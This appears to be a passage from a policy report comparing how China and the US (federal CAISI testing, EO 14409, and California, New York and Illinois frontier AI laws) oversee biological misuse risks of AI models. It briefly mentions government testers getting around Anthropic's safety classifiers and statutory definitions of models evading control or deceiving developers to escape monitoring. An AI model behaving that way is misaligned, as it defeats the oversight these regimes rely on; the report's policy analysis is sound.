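The registry is older than the Interim Measures. The CAC and three other bodies created it through rules on recommendation algorithms, which took effect in March 2022 and were aimed mainly at news feeds, video apps and online shops. Rules on "deep synthesis", meaning AI-generated or AI-altered content, extended it to generative algorithms in January 2023. Article 17 of the Interim Measures refers providers to the same procedure.

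Article 24 of the 2022 rules gives the provider ten working days after the service starts to submit its name, the form of the service, the field in which it will use the algorithm, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and a text for publication. The cyberspace authorities then have 30 working days to register a complete filing, issue a number and publish the entry. If the filing is incomplete, they must refuse registration and tell the provider why within the same period. A registered provider must show its number on its website or app and update the entry within ten working days of a relevant change.

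The listed items are mostly facts about the service and how its algorithm works, and none concerns what a user could do with the model in a laboratory.

### Filing the generative AI service

The second procedure, which Chinese companies usually call large-model filing, takes more work, and companies complete it before launch. The provider applies to the cyberspace office of its province, which checks the documents and can try out the service before passing the application to the CAC in Beijing for further review. The application normally contains a security assessment report, the user agreement, the rules staff followed when labelling the training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The provider runs the required tests itself or hires someone to run them. GB/T 45654-2025, the recommended standard that officials use in filing, describes what the tests should cover.

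A company that builds an app on someone else's filed model only has to register the app with the local cyberspace office and display the model's name and filing number. The CAC reported that 302 services had completed the full filing by the end of 2024, and that local offices had registered another 105 apps or functions.

The Interim Measures call this a filing, but for a provider it differs little from a licence. They set no deadline for the decision and no detailed grounds for refusal. A provider whose application fails can revise its documents, retrain or filter the model and apply again, but it cannot lawfully open the service to the public in the meantime. If it launches anyway, Article 21 lets officials issue a warning and order it to correct the breach. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. Other laws, including the Cybersecurity Law, may add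 fines.

Chinese officials check whether providers have filed. In April 2025 the CAC began a three-month campaign against the misuse of AI and named public apps operating without filing or registration among its first targets. In June it said it had acted against more than 3,500 AI products. That total includes other violations, such as tools for making fake nude images, so it does not show how many providers had failed to file.

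### Whether a Chinese filing covers biological capability

Neither Article 17 nor the algorithm rules require a provider to report whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. The subjects of the 2018 security assessment reflect regulators' concerns and include checking users' identities, keeping logs, stopping the spread of illegal information and cooperating with the authorities. The content rules in Article 4 of the Interim Measures have a similar emphasis. They ban inciting subversion or separatism and promoting terrorism, violence or false information.

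Two provisions could nevertheless bring biological misuse to officials' attention. Article 4 also forbids content that endangers national security, and a reviewer could reasonably apply that to instructions for a biological weapon. Article 14 requires providers that find users engaging in illegal activity to warn, restrict or cut off those users, keep the records and report the matter to the authorities. Unlawfully making or spreading dangerous pathogens is a crime in China, so a provider that discovered a customer attempting this would have to report it. The US has no equivalent federal requirement for AI developers.

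But Article 14 concerns what users do, so it doesn't require a provider to look for dangerous abilities before anyone has misused them, or to tell the government about a worrying test result. Officials could ask for more under Article 19, which obliges providers to explain their training data and algorithms during an inspection, but it doesn't require providers to volunteer anything about biology.

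### How the two duties compare

The US reporting requirement, which was designed to find dangerous capabilities, has lapsed. China's filing requirement is in force, but it focuses mainly on public opinion and content.

| | US reporting under Executive Order 14110 | Chinese filing under Article 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Revoked in January 2025 | In force |
| What triggers it | Training a very large model, or planning to | Offering certain services to the public in China |
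| Biological weapons | Named; results due if the company had run tests | Not named |
| Power to stop a launch | None | Yes, for the service |
| Open-weight release | Covered if training exceeded the threshold | Not covered unless someone also offers a service |

The difference in triggers matters most for open-weight models. An American company that passed the general threshold had to report whether it meant to sell access to the model, publish the weights or keep the model to itself. In China, companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have to file their public chatbots, but publishing the same models' weights is not in itself a service under Article 17. The chatbot that officials review may also behave differently from the model that people download, because the chatbot can have filters that the weights lack.

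A content review is good enough for biology as long as the chatbot keeps refusing dangerous questions, since an attacker then gets no help from it. But the review only shows officials how the service responds to the questions they tried. The American reports were meant to show what the model could do without its safeguards, which matters if a user gets round the filters or someone steals the weights.

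One clear advantage of the Chinese system is that officials can act on what they learn, by refusing a filing or suspending a service. Commerce would have needed another legal power to act on a report. China could also add biological tests to its procedure fairly easily, without rewriting the Interim Measures, because Article 17 leaves the content of the security assessment to other state rules. In the United States, a comparable duty would require a new act of Congress or an administration willing to use the Defense Production Act again.

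## Government testing before release

A developer's report to the government contains only what the developer looked for and found. Officials who test a model themselves can look for dangers the developer missed, and testing before release leaves time to act on them. In the United States, CAISI runs such tests, including some on biology, but developers take part voluntarily. In China, several state-backed bodies test models and at least one has tested for biological risk, but none appears able to require biological testing before release.

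### How CAISI tests a model

CAISI relies on agreements with individual companies. It signed the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute. Under these agreements, the institute would receive each company's major new models before and after public release, and the two sides would study how to evaluate them, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*.

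On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect directions from the Commerce Secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* does not specify which terms changed.

Developers frequently give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. This is especially useful in biology, because a finished model may refuse a question about a pathogen, and evaluators then can't tell whether it could have answered correctly. They can measure what the model is able to do with the safeguards off, and they can use the finished model to measure how hard its safeguards are to get around.

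Specialists from other agencies can take part through TRAINS, a taskforce on the national security risks of AI that CAISI convenes. The institute set it up in November 2024 with members from several agencies, including the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. Chemical and biological security was one of its original subjects. NIST is mainly a measurement agency, so it needs outside experts to judge whether a model's answer about a pathogen is dangerous or only sounds dangerous. Some of what those experts know is classified, and the 2026 agreements allow testing in classified environments.

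After a test, CAISI gives its findings to the company, which decides what to do about them. NIST calls any resulting changes "voluntary product improvements".

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, or roughly two a month since the first agreements. Some were of unreleased models, but the total also appears to include models already on the market. NIST did not list the models or disclose how many of the evaluations covered biology.

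### What is public about the biological tests

CAISI's remit includes biology. The office changed its name in autumn 2026, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its current tasks. These include leading unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

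The most detailed public results date from late 2024, when the American institute and its British counterpart published joint evaluations of two models they had tested before release, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Both covered biology. The American testers used questions about practical research tasks and compared the models' scores with those of earlier models. These questions measured general ability in laboratory science, which could help an attacker but is also useful to ordinary biologists.

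In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of their safeguards work with both institutes. Anthropic had let the two teams attack several versions of its "constitutional classifiers", filters it uses mainly to block help with CBRN weapons. The testers found ways around the filters, and Anthropic reported that it had fixed the weaknesses and redesigned part of the system. For OpenAI, the British institute tested the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, while CAISI's main contribution was finding security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session.

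This is good evidence that government testers can improve a company's biological safeguards. It is weaker evidence about CAISI's own biological work, since the British institute did that part of the testing for OpenAI. The companies also wrote the accounts themselves and chose what to include.

The public does not know which biological tests CAISI has run on 2026 models before release, or how the models scored. It also does not know what result CAISI would consider alarming, or whether any company has changed its plans because of a test result.

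The clearest recent example of a government test is in chemistry. In October 2026 Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, published DualChem, a set of 600 questions developed with CAISI about chemistry that has both harmless and harmful uses. Scale tested about 30 leading models, which generally answered about 50% of the questions correctly. The best scored roughly 67%. Models often recognised that a question could have a harmful use and answered it anyway. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the government chose chemistry as the first subject, and Scale has offered to build similar tests in any field officials care about. A biological version would therefore be feasible, but neither Scale nor CAISI has announced one.

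Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed list of what a model got right about pathogens could help an attacker. Scale also withholds its questions because models that have seen a test in training can score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure. But these reasons apply mostly to questions and answers. In 2024, the two institutes published overall results and a description of the method without revealing much else.

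### What the June 2026 order covers

Executive Order 14409 created a second voluntary route for testing models before release. As press accounts report, the programme tests hacking ability. Section 3(a) calls for a classified process to assess "the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models" and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The White House's published text does not mention biology, pathogens or weapons of mass destruction.

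A developer may ask the government whether a model under development meets that threshold. If it does, the developer may offer the 30 days of access and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will receive the model early, chiefly to protect critical infrastructure. A model that was exceptionally good at biology but mediocre at hacking would not be covered.

Officials could still test a covered model for biological risks. The order does not limit what the government may test once it has the model, beyond any terms of use that it agrees with the developer. The most capable general-purpose models tend to be strong in several fields, so a model that meets the cyber threshold may also have biological capabilities worth testing. Officials could run those tests during the same 30 days if the developer agreed, but the order does not ask them to.

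Under the order, the government can get access to a model up to 30 days before its release to the trusted partners. The public may get the model later, so the government could in practice have it for more than 30 days before general release. Many summaries also get this period slightly wrong. King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, a law firm's guide, describes access up to 30 days before public release.

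After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered. The agency also helps develop the tests that inform this decision. Liu (2026), in *Strengthening EO 14409’s Approach to Frontier AI Through Independent Assessment*, objects that nobody outside government can catch a mistake if the same official sets the standard and applies it. Her proposal for the Federation of American Scientists would bring in federally funded research centres as third-party assessors, which already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers. This could make the cyber tests more reliable, but the centres would need a different instruction before they could assess biological risk.

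### The framework that the White House kept confidential

Officials finished designing the voluntary framework within the order's 60-day deadline, Stanciuc (2026) reported on 4 August in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. The White House had not released the document, the measures it would use or a starting date, according to Wang (2026) in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*.

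The framework was still secret in September. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither the administration nor the companies had to release a review's results or even disclose that it had taken place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that the company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive". As of early December, there was no sign that the White House had published the framework.

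The final framework may therefore be broader than the order. CAISI, whose remit includes biosecurity, plays a role in it, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). If CAISI runs its usual tests on models it receives through the framework, those tests may cover biology. However, the officials who announced the framework described cybersecurity assessments, and the order required nothing more. Without the framework's text, the safest reading is that it covers hacking and that biological testing still depends on CAISI's separate agreements.

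The secrecy weakens the framework as a safeguard even if the tests are good. Customers cannot find out whether a model was reviewed, and a company that declines to take part does not hurt its reputation. Other developers cannot learn from the results. According to the CBS News report, Anthropic disclosed that it had stopped several efforts by scientists to use Claude for research that might have led to biological weapons. The public has no comparable information from the government's tests.

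### Whether a company can really refuse

A developer can legally refuse both CAISI's tests and the June framework, and can legally ignore a bad result. According to King & Spalding, the White House denied on social media that it was conducting oversight of AI models and called such oversight "government overreach".

The order authorises no mandatory licence, but the administration restricted exports of Anthropic's Fable and Mythos for part of June and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. A company that has to wait for officials to approve a release is in much the same position as one that needs a licence.

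The law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggests that developers consider whether their release schedules should allow for 30 days of government access. The firm also thinks the voluntary framework could become the foundation for more substantial federal oversight. A company that allows for those 30 days will find it easier to comply if testing becomes compulsory, and has less reason to resist when officials ask for early access.

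The Commerce Department formally restricted Fable and Mythos, but Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle for influence among White House staff, cabinet members and business leaders. CAISI seems to have tested the model only days before Anthropic took it offline. Its director, Chris Fall, received a briefing on the model's technical abilities, but the test results apparently had little effect on the decision. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, later pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic to reopen access.

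If that account is correct, the government has leverage over companies, but it has little to do with the tests. A company could conclude that it should stay on good terms with senior officials without concluding that it should submit every model for careful examination.

The argument that the tests are in effect compulsory is even weaker for biology. The fears about Fable concerned hacking, and no known federal restriction on an AI model has been based on biological danger. A developer that refused a biological test would not be refusing anything the June order requests. However, the export control statute's provision on weapons of mass destruction might give Commerce a stronger legal basis to act in a biological case, whether or not the developer had agreed to a test.

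### CAISI's money, leaders and publications

CAISI has strong technical staff, including its head of AI safety, the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano, but its leadership has been unstable. In April 2026 the White House removed a new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer links the decision partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Burns's replacement resigned within months, and by November the head of NIST was also serving as acting director, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

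The office is also small. Transformer puts the UK AI Security Institute's funding at almost six times CAISI's, while the Associated Press puts it at about eight times. The two figures differ mainly because they count CAISI's money differently:

- Transformer counts $10 million from Congress and half of a $10 million loan spread over two years: 10 + (10 / 2) = $15 million. Six times that is $90 million.
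- The Associated Press counts only the $10 million a year from Congress. Eight times that is $80 million.

Both comparisons therefore imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million. The British institute also has more than three times as many staff as CAISI. Like CAISI, it has no direct regulatory powers, but it appears to have more influence. Transformer points out that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have reported weaknesses that the companies did not publish, but on the public record, American companies' models have received more useful scrutiny from the British government than from the US government.

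The administration halted CAISI's model assessment reports in June, according to Transformer, and the Associated Press reported in November that the office had stopped publishing its research. Members of Congress began asking for an explanation in August. NIST (2026) still released an assessment of a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, on 17 July, and CAISI has since issued guidance on handling incidents during AI training and evaluation, which appears on the NIST website under the office's new name. Outsiders most lack an account of how leading American models performed before release.

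In October the White House planned to put three senior CAISI officials under Michael Kratsios, its director of science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Reuters, citing the news site The Information, reported that a White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Supporters think being closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and perhaps more money. Critics told the Associated Press that officials could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry, and that this danger extends to decisions about biological weapons.

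CAISI's main weakness in June was that decision-makers did not rely on its tests, and an office inside the White House would be harder to ignore. But a negative finding about a major company's model could then become inconvenient for the same officials who control the model's release. Publishing the findings regularly would partly address this, because outsiders could see when a decision departed from the evidence.

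### Proposals to make testing compulsory

Of the proposals before Congress, Gottheimer and Lawler's American AI Security Act would change the rules on biological misuse the most, because it would require a government review before release, and that review would cover biological weapons.

Other bills would strengthen CAISI but still let developers refuse its tests. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee considered in June, would write CAISI's existing functions into law, making it harder for a future administration to abolish or redirect the office. It would also raise CAISI's funding to $20 million, the most that House budget rules allowed, and commission a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST and receive more powers.

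The draft Great American AI Act would have gone further by giving CAISI $100 million and a new role in licensing private auditors. Transformer reported that the largest developers would have had to hire a licensed auditor but could have ignored its recommendations. Such a requirement lets the company choose its tester and would cover biology only if the audit standards did. Illinois has also chosen independent audits.

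Voluntary arrangements could also reduce the demand for government tests. Since the White House Accord of September 2026, leading companies have promoted their own outside evaluators. Companies can limit what these evaluators see and can stop using them. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology organisation, asked in the Associated Press report what role that leaves for government testing. In biology, government testing has a fairly clear role because its testers can draw on classified weapons knowledge that most private firms lack.

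### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

CAISI can test an open-weight model without an agreement because it can download the weights. It has assessed several Chinese models this way, and at least one assessment covered biology.

That model was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, with overall abilities similar to GPT-5.2's, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. Its safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models CAISI compared it with, but according to NIST, it appeared harder to manipulate with prompts than other Chinese open-weight models.

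The finding about biological questions is useful but limited, because users can get around an open-weight model's safeguards. It matters more how much GLM-5.2 could contribute to a biological weapon without those safeguards, which the share of questions it refuses does not measure.

CAISI's other assessments of Chinese models have focused on general ability and hacking. CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI released in November 2025, on cyber tasks, software engineering, scientific knowledge and mathematics, and found it only modestly better than an earlier DeepSeek model. A test of scientific knowledge may include biology, but it does not measure whether a model would help with a weapon. The main finding of CAISI's April 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro was that the model was about eight months behind the leading models. CAISI's preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 compared overall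 and cyber ability, and based the cyber estimate on a single set of 41 tasks.

All of these tests come after release, which limits their value as a safeguard. NIST published the GLM-5.2 results 31 days after the model came out, by which time people around the world could already have copied it.

Restrictions on American models may increase the use of open-weight models such as GLM-5.2, which appeared within days of the government's action against Fable and Mythos. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues that such restrictions make open-weight models more attractive. The article does not measure how many users switched, but any who did moved from closed models that a developer can monitor to an open one with weaker safeguards on biological questions.

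### State-backed testing in China

Chinese providers that file a public service must already run their own safety tests. The state also supports several bodies that test models directly, but their purposes differ from CAISI's.

In July 2026 a research centre under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology began building a safety benchmark and invited companies and experts to help. It will cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that the tests will combine automated attacks with human review and cover 31 risks in five categories.

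The benchmark's public description does not name biological weapons. It covers 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in GB/T 45654-2025, the recommended standard that officials use in filing, so the centre may have based the benchmark on that standard. If so, biology would probably fall only under a general heading such as national security. A test of resistance to "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards, could also include biological requests if the designers added them.

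Companies could choose whether to join the project. The benchmark is still being built, and no developer is currently required to pass it. However, the centre described it as a way to support compliance across the industry, and Chinese authorities have turned voluntary technical work into requirements before. They could, for instance, ask for benchmark results in the filing process.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the same ministry, has run safety tests of large models with an industry alliance since 2024. The early rounds focused on content, data security and ethics, much like the filing system. They were not designed to test whether a model could help a novice make a weapon, and developers did not have to pass them before releasing a model.

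Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, has done the most relevant work. In July 2025 it published tests of Chinese and foreign models in seven areas of severe risk, including biological and chemical misuse. It sorted the results into green, yellow and red zones, where models in the yellow zone need stronger precautions. The researchers could not rule out that most of the models belonged in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risk, but said firmer claims would require more detailed study. American companies had reached a similar conclusion about some of their own models that year.

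These tests show that Chinese institutions have the expertise to examine biological risk and are willing to publish their findings, even when they reflect badly on Chinese models. But the laboratory tested the models as research. It has no power to require access before release or to hold back a model that falls in the yellow zone, and the companies whose models it tested did not have to respond.

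Chinese representatives present the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, as the country's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. It is a network of existing organisations, including the communications academy and Shanghai AI Laboratory, and serves mainly as a channel for research and international discussion. Its members can test for biological risk, as the Shanghai laboratory has done, but the association cannot compel a developer to take part. A foreign government could therefore approach the association to compare biological test results, but the association could not promise access to any company's unreleased model.

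## US state laws on catastrophic risk

The US has no federal duty to test AI models for biological misuse or report the results, but three states have passed laws that come closer to imposing one. California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 will take effect on 1 January 2027. All three laws refer to biological weapons in nearly identical words and set penalties for developers that violate them.

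Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 53 as the first US law on the safety of "frontier" AI, meaning the most advanced models. California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it.

### What SB 53 counts as a catastrophic risk

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the incident must also involve a model doing one of these things:

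- giving "expert-level assistance in the creation or release of" a CBRN weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The law excludes risks from information that anyone could find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. Much of the relevant information in biology is already public, so a developer could argue that its model had only repeated published material. That argument is weaker if the model worked out why a particular user's procedure had failed, because no website would have answered that question. To decide whether a test result reveals a catastrophic risk, a developer therefore has to compare the model with other sources, much as researchers do when they measure uplift.

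### Which developers and models it covers

A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as in Biden's reporting order. The count includes the original training run and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started training, such a model. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

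These definitions leave out some models that could matter for biological misuse. SB 53 covers only models trained on broad data and designed for general output, so it excludes specialised models trained on proteins or genetic sequences. Unlike Biden's order, it has no lower threshold for biological models. A start-up with plenty of investment but little revenue could also train a frontier model without having to write a safety plan.

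California's legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies might pose catastrophic risks in future. It told the state's Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to change the definitions.

### The safety plan and the transparency report

A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety plan, which the law calls a "frontier AI framework". The plan has to describe how the company:

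- sets and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk;
- applies safeguards based on the results;
- reviews those safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
- uses outside assessors;
- protects the weights of unreleased models from theft.

The company chooses its own thresholds and tests. The law requires it to describe its approach to using outside assessors but doesn't clearly require it to hire any. The company must review the plan at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change.

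Frontier developers must publish a transparency report before or when they release a new frontier model. For smaller frontier developers, the report covers basic facts such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved.

The duty in SB 53 also applies to open-weight models, because the law defines deployment to include making a model available for others to copy or modify. In this respect SB 53 is broader than China's filing rules, which cover public services.

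Developers can redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, which makes the published results harder to check. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

### Incident reports, internal use and whistleblowers

Frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

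- someone gains access to, alters or steals a model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

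Developers will therefore usually have nothing to report in biology until someone has been harmed. Even the theft of a dangerous model's weights is not reportable by itself.

Large developers must also send the Office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Summaries are due every three months, unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule. Officials can therefore learn about a model before its public release.

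The whistleblower rules protect employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer cannot punish them for telling the Attorney General or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. If an employee shows in court that a disclosure contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting such concerns.

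### Penalties

The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for each violation, such as failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident, making a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or breaking its own safety plan. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum per violation is 0.2% of annual revenue.

Smaller frontier developers, like large ones, must report incidents and publish basic transparency reports, but SB 53's penalty clause does not cover them, so they face no fine under the law if they fail to report an incident. Their employees can still sue them under the whistleblower rules.

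### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment to it on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's note *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment brought the law much closer to California's. It narrowed the group of large developers by defining them by revenue instead of computing power, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

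The amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same CBRN clause, casualty and damage figures, and thresholds as SB 53. It also requires a safety plan, transparency reports and summaries of internal-use risk, but differs in several ways:

- Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, counted from when they determine that one has occurred or have enough facts to reasonably believe so.
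- The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.
- A large developer cannot develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement that lists its owners and contacts.
- A new office in the Department of Financial Services can make further rules, including on reporting and publication.

Companies already operating in New York will need to file a disclosure statement before the new year to avoid a gap in registration. The statement is a registration and does not involve an assessment of the model. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

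The amended Act has no whistleblower section of its own, and its penalties are much lower than the original's. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* puts the original penalties at up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

### Illinois and the independent audit

Illinois became the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier models when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law, formally the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, shares California's definition of catastrophic risk and has similar whistleblower rules. Its penalties match New York's. Developers must report incidents to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe one has occurred.

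Incident reporting, transparency reports and registration begin on 1 January 2027. The duties to publish a safety plan and undergo an annual audit begin a year later.

The auditor and the developer cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor must have access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

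Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this outside verification with earlier laws' reliance on documents that developers write themselves. The audit should make it harder for a company to falsely claim that it ran a biological test. The auditor checks whether the company complied with the law, which includes following its own plan, and assesses its internal controls. The law does not require the auditor to test the model for biological risk or to judge whether the company's threshold is low enough. A company that follows a weak plan could therefore pass the audit.

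California passed two laws on AI auditing in September 2026, but neither requires an audit. Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in AI risk. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) explicitly states that developers do not have to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from a model, a completed audit can count as evidence but does not settle the case. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary.

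AB 1405 requires the same agency to set up a public registry of auditors by 1 January 2029 and, from that date, bars unregistered people from selling or conducting the audits it covers, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registered auditors must meet standards of independence. These two laws could improve the quality of voluntary audits in California, and would make a future audit requirement easier to introduce.

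### A worked example of a dangerous finding

Suppose a developer had revenue of $800 million last year and has trained a model with 3 x 10^26 operations. On 10 January 2027, its testers find that the model, with its safeguards off, gives expert-level help with a biological weapon. The help goes well beyond public sources and could contribute to an attack that harms thousands of people. Staff use the model, but nobody outside the company has used it. The company plans to release it in April.

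**In January,** the company does not have to report an incident in any of the three states, because nobody has been harmed and the model has not deceived anyone. It must still follow the safety plan that California and New York require. If the plan calls for stronger security or a pause in internal use at this level of risk, failing to take that step is a violation.

If the company reports at the end of each quarter, the finding may reach officials by the end of March, 80 days after the discovery, through the summary of internal-use risks. But the summary covers only risks from the company's own use of the model, so a company that treated the finding purely as a risk from future customers might leave it out. An employee on the safety team could tell the California or Illinois authorities sooner, with legal protection, if they reasonably believed the danger was specific and substantial.

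If the company releases the model in April, all three states require it to publish a summary of its assessment and the results. It can redact details that would help an attacker. If it keeps the model private, it does not have to publish a transparency report, and the public may never learn of the finding.

**After release,** if a customer used the model in an attack that injured many people, the company would have to report it to New York and Illinois within 72 hours and to California within 15 days. If more people were in imminent danger, the company would have to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. If it stopped the customer before anyone was hurt, it would probably have no incident to report.

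| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a published safety plan | Yes | Yes | From 2028 |
| Report the test result promptly | No | No | No |
| Summarise internal-use risk for the state | Usually every three months | Usually every three months | Usually every three months |
| Publish a summary of the result on release | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report an incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
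| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Release forbidden by the law itself | No | No | No |

None of the laws forbids releasing the model. The company's own plan might, for example by ruling out release until certain safeguards work, and breaking that promise would be a violation. But the company could weaken the relevant threshold in its plan, release the model under the revised plan, and publish its justification up to 30 days after the change. It would still have to describe the risk honestly.

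Suppose the company instead releases the model in breach of its plan and also leaves the biological result out of its report. If each state's courts treated these as two violations, and its first two, the maximum penalties once all the duties apply would be:

- California: $1 million + $1 million = $2 million.
- New York: $1 million + $3 million = $4 million.
- Illinois: $1 million + $3 million = $4 million.

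The $10 million total is 1.25% of the company's revenue. Victims' lawsuits might be the bigger financial threat, and all three statutes leave ordinary liability law in place. A published finding that the model could help make a weapon would be useful evidence for the victims.

### The first year of SB 53

By early December 2026, SB 53 had been in force for 11 months. The public has no right to see what developers have filed about biology in that time, because incident reports, internal-use summaries and employees' reports are all exempt from California's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report on incidents. The report will contain only anonymised, combined information and must leave out anything that would compromise public safety, so a biological incident might be hard to recognise in it.

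Companies publish information on biology in their safety plans and in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. SB 53 accepts system cards as transparency reports. The largest developers were already publishing such documents voluntarily, so the law's main effect on them is that they now risk a penalty if they stop publishing or misdescribe their biological tests.

Enforcement is harder to observe. A lawsuit by the Attorney General against a developer would normally be public, but officials could also persuade a company to correct a document without announcing it. The annual reports SB 53 requires do not have to list investigations.

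The Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report, *Trust but Verify*, is the most detailed study of SB 53 so far. Singer, Bateman and colleagues find that several risks that were hypothetical when the law passed are now documented. Their examples are models that exploited unknown software flaws and broke into external databases, so this evidence concerns hacking more than biology. They conclude that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also want the state to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

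The report treats important parts of the law as unsettled, including which companies it should cover, how detailed safety plans must be, and how officials should sort through incident reports. For biology, the level of detail in these plans may matter most. The Attorney General can enforce little if a company's plan says only that it will "assess biological risk", but can hold the company to a plan that names the tests and the score that triggers extra safeguards.

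Several contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in the outcome. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar is now at Anthropic, and Michael Chen is at the California office that receives the reports. Carnegie discloses these moves. They do not undermine the recommendations, some of which would increase scrutiny of Anthropic.

### Whether disclosure makes anyone safer

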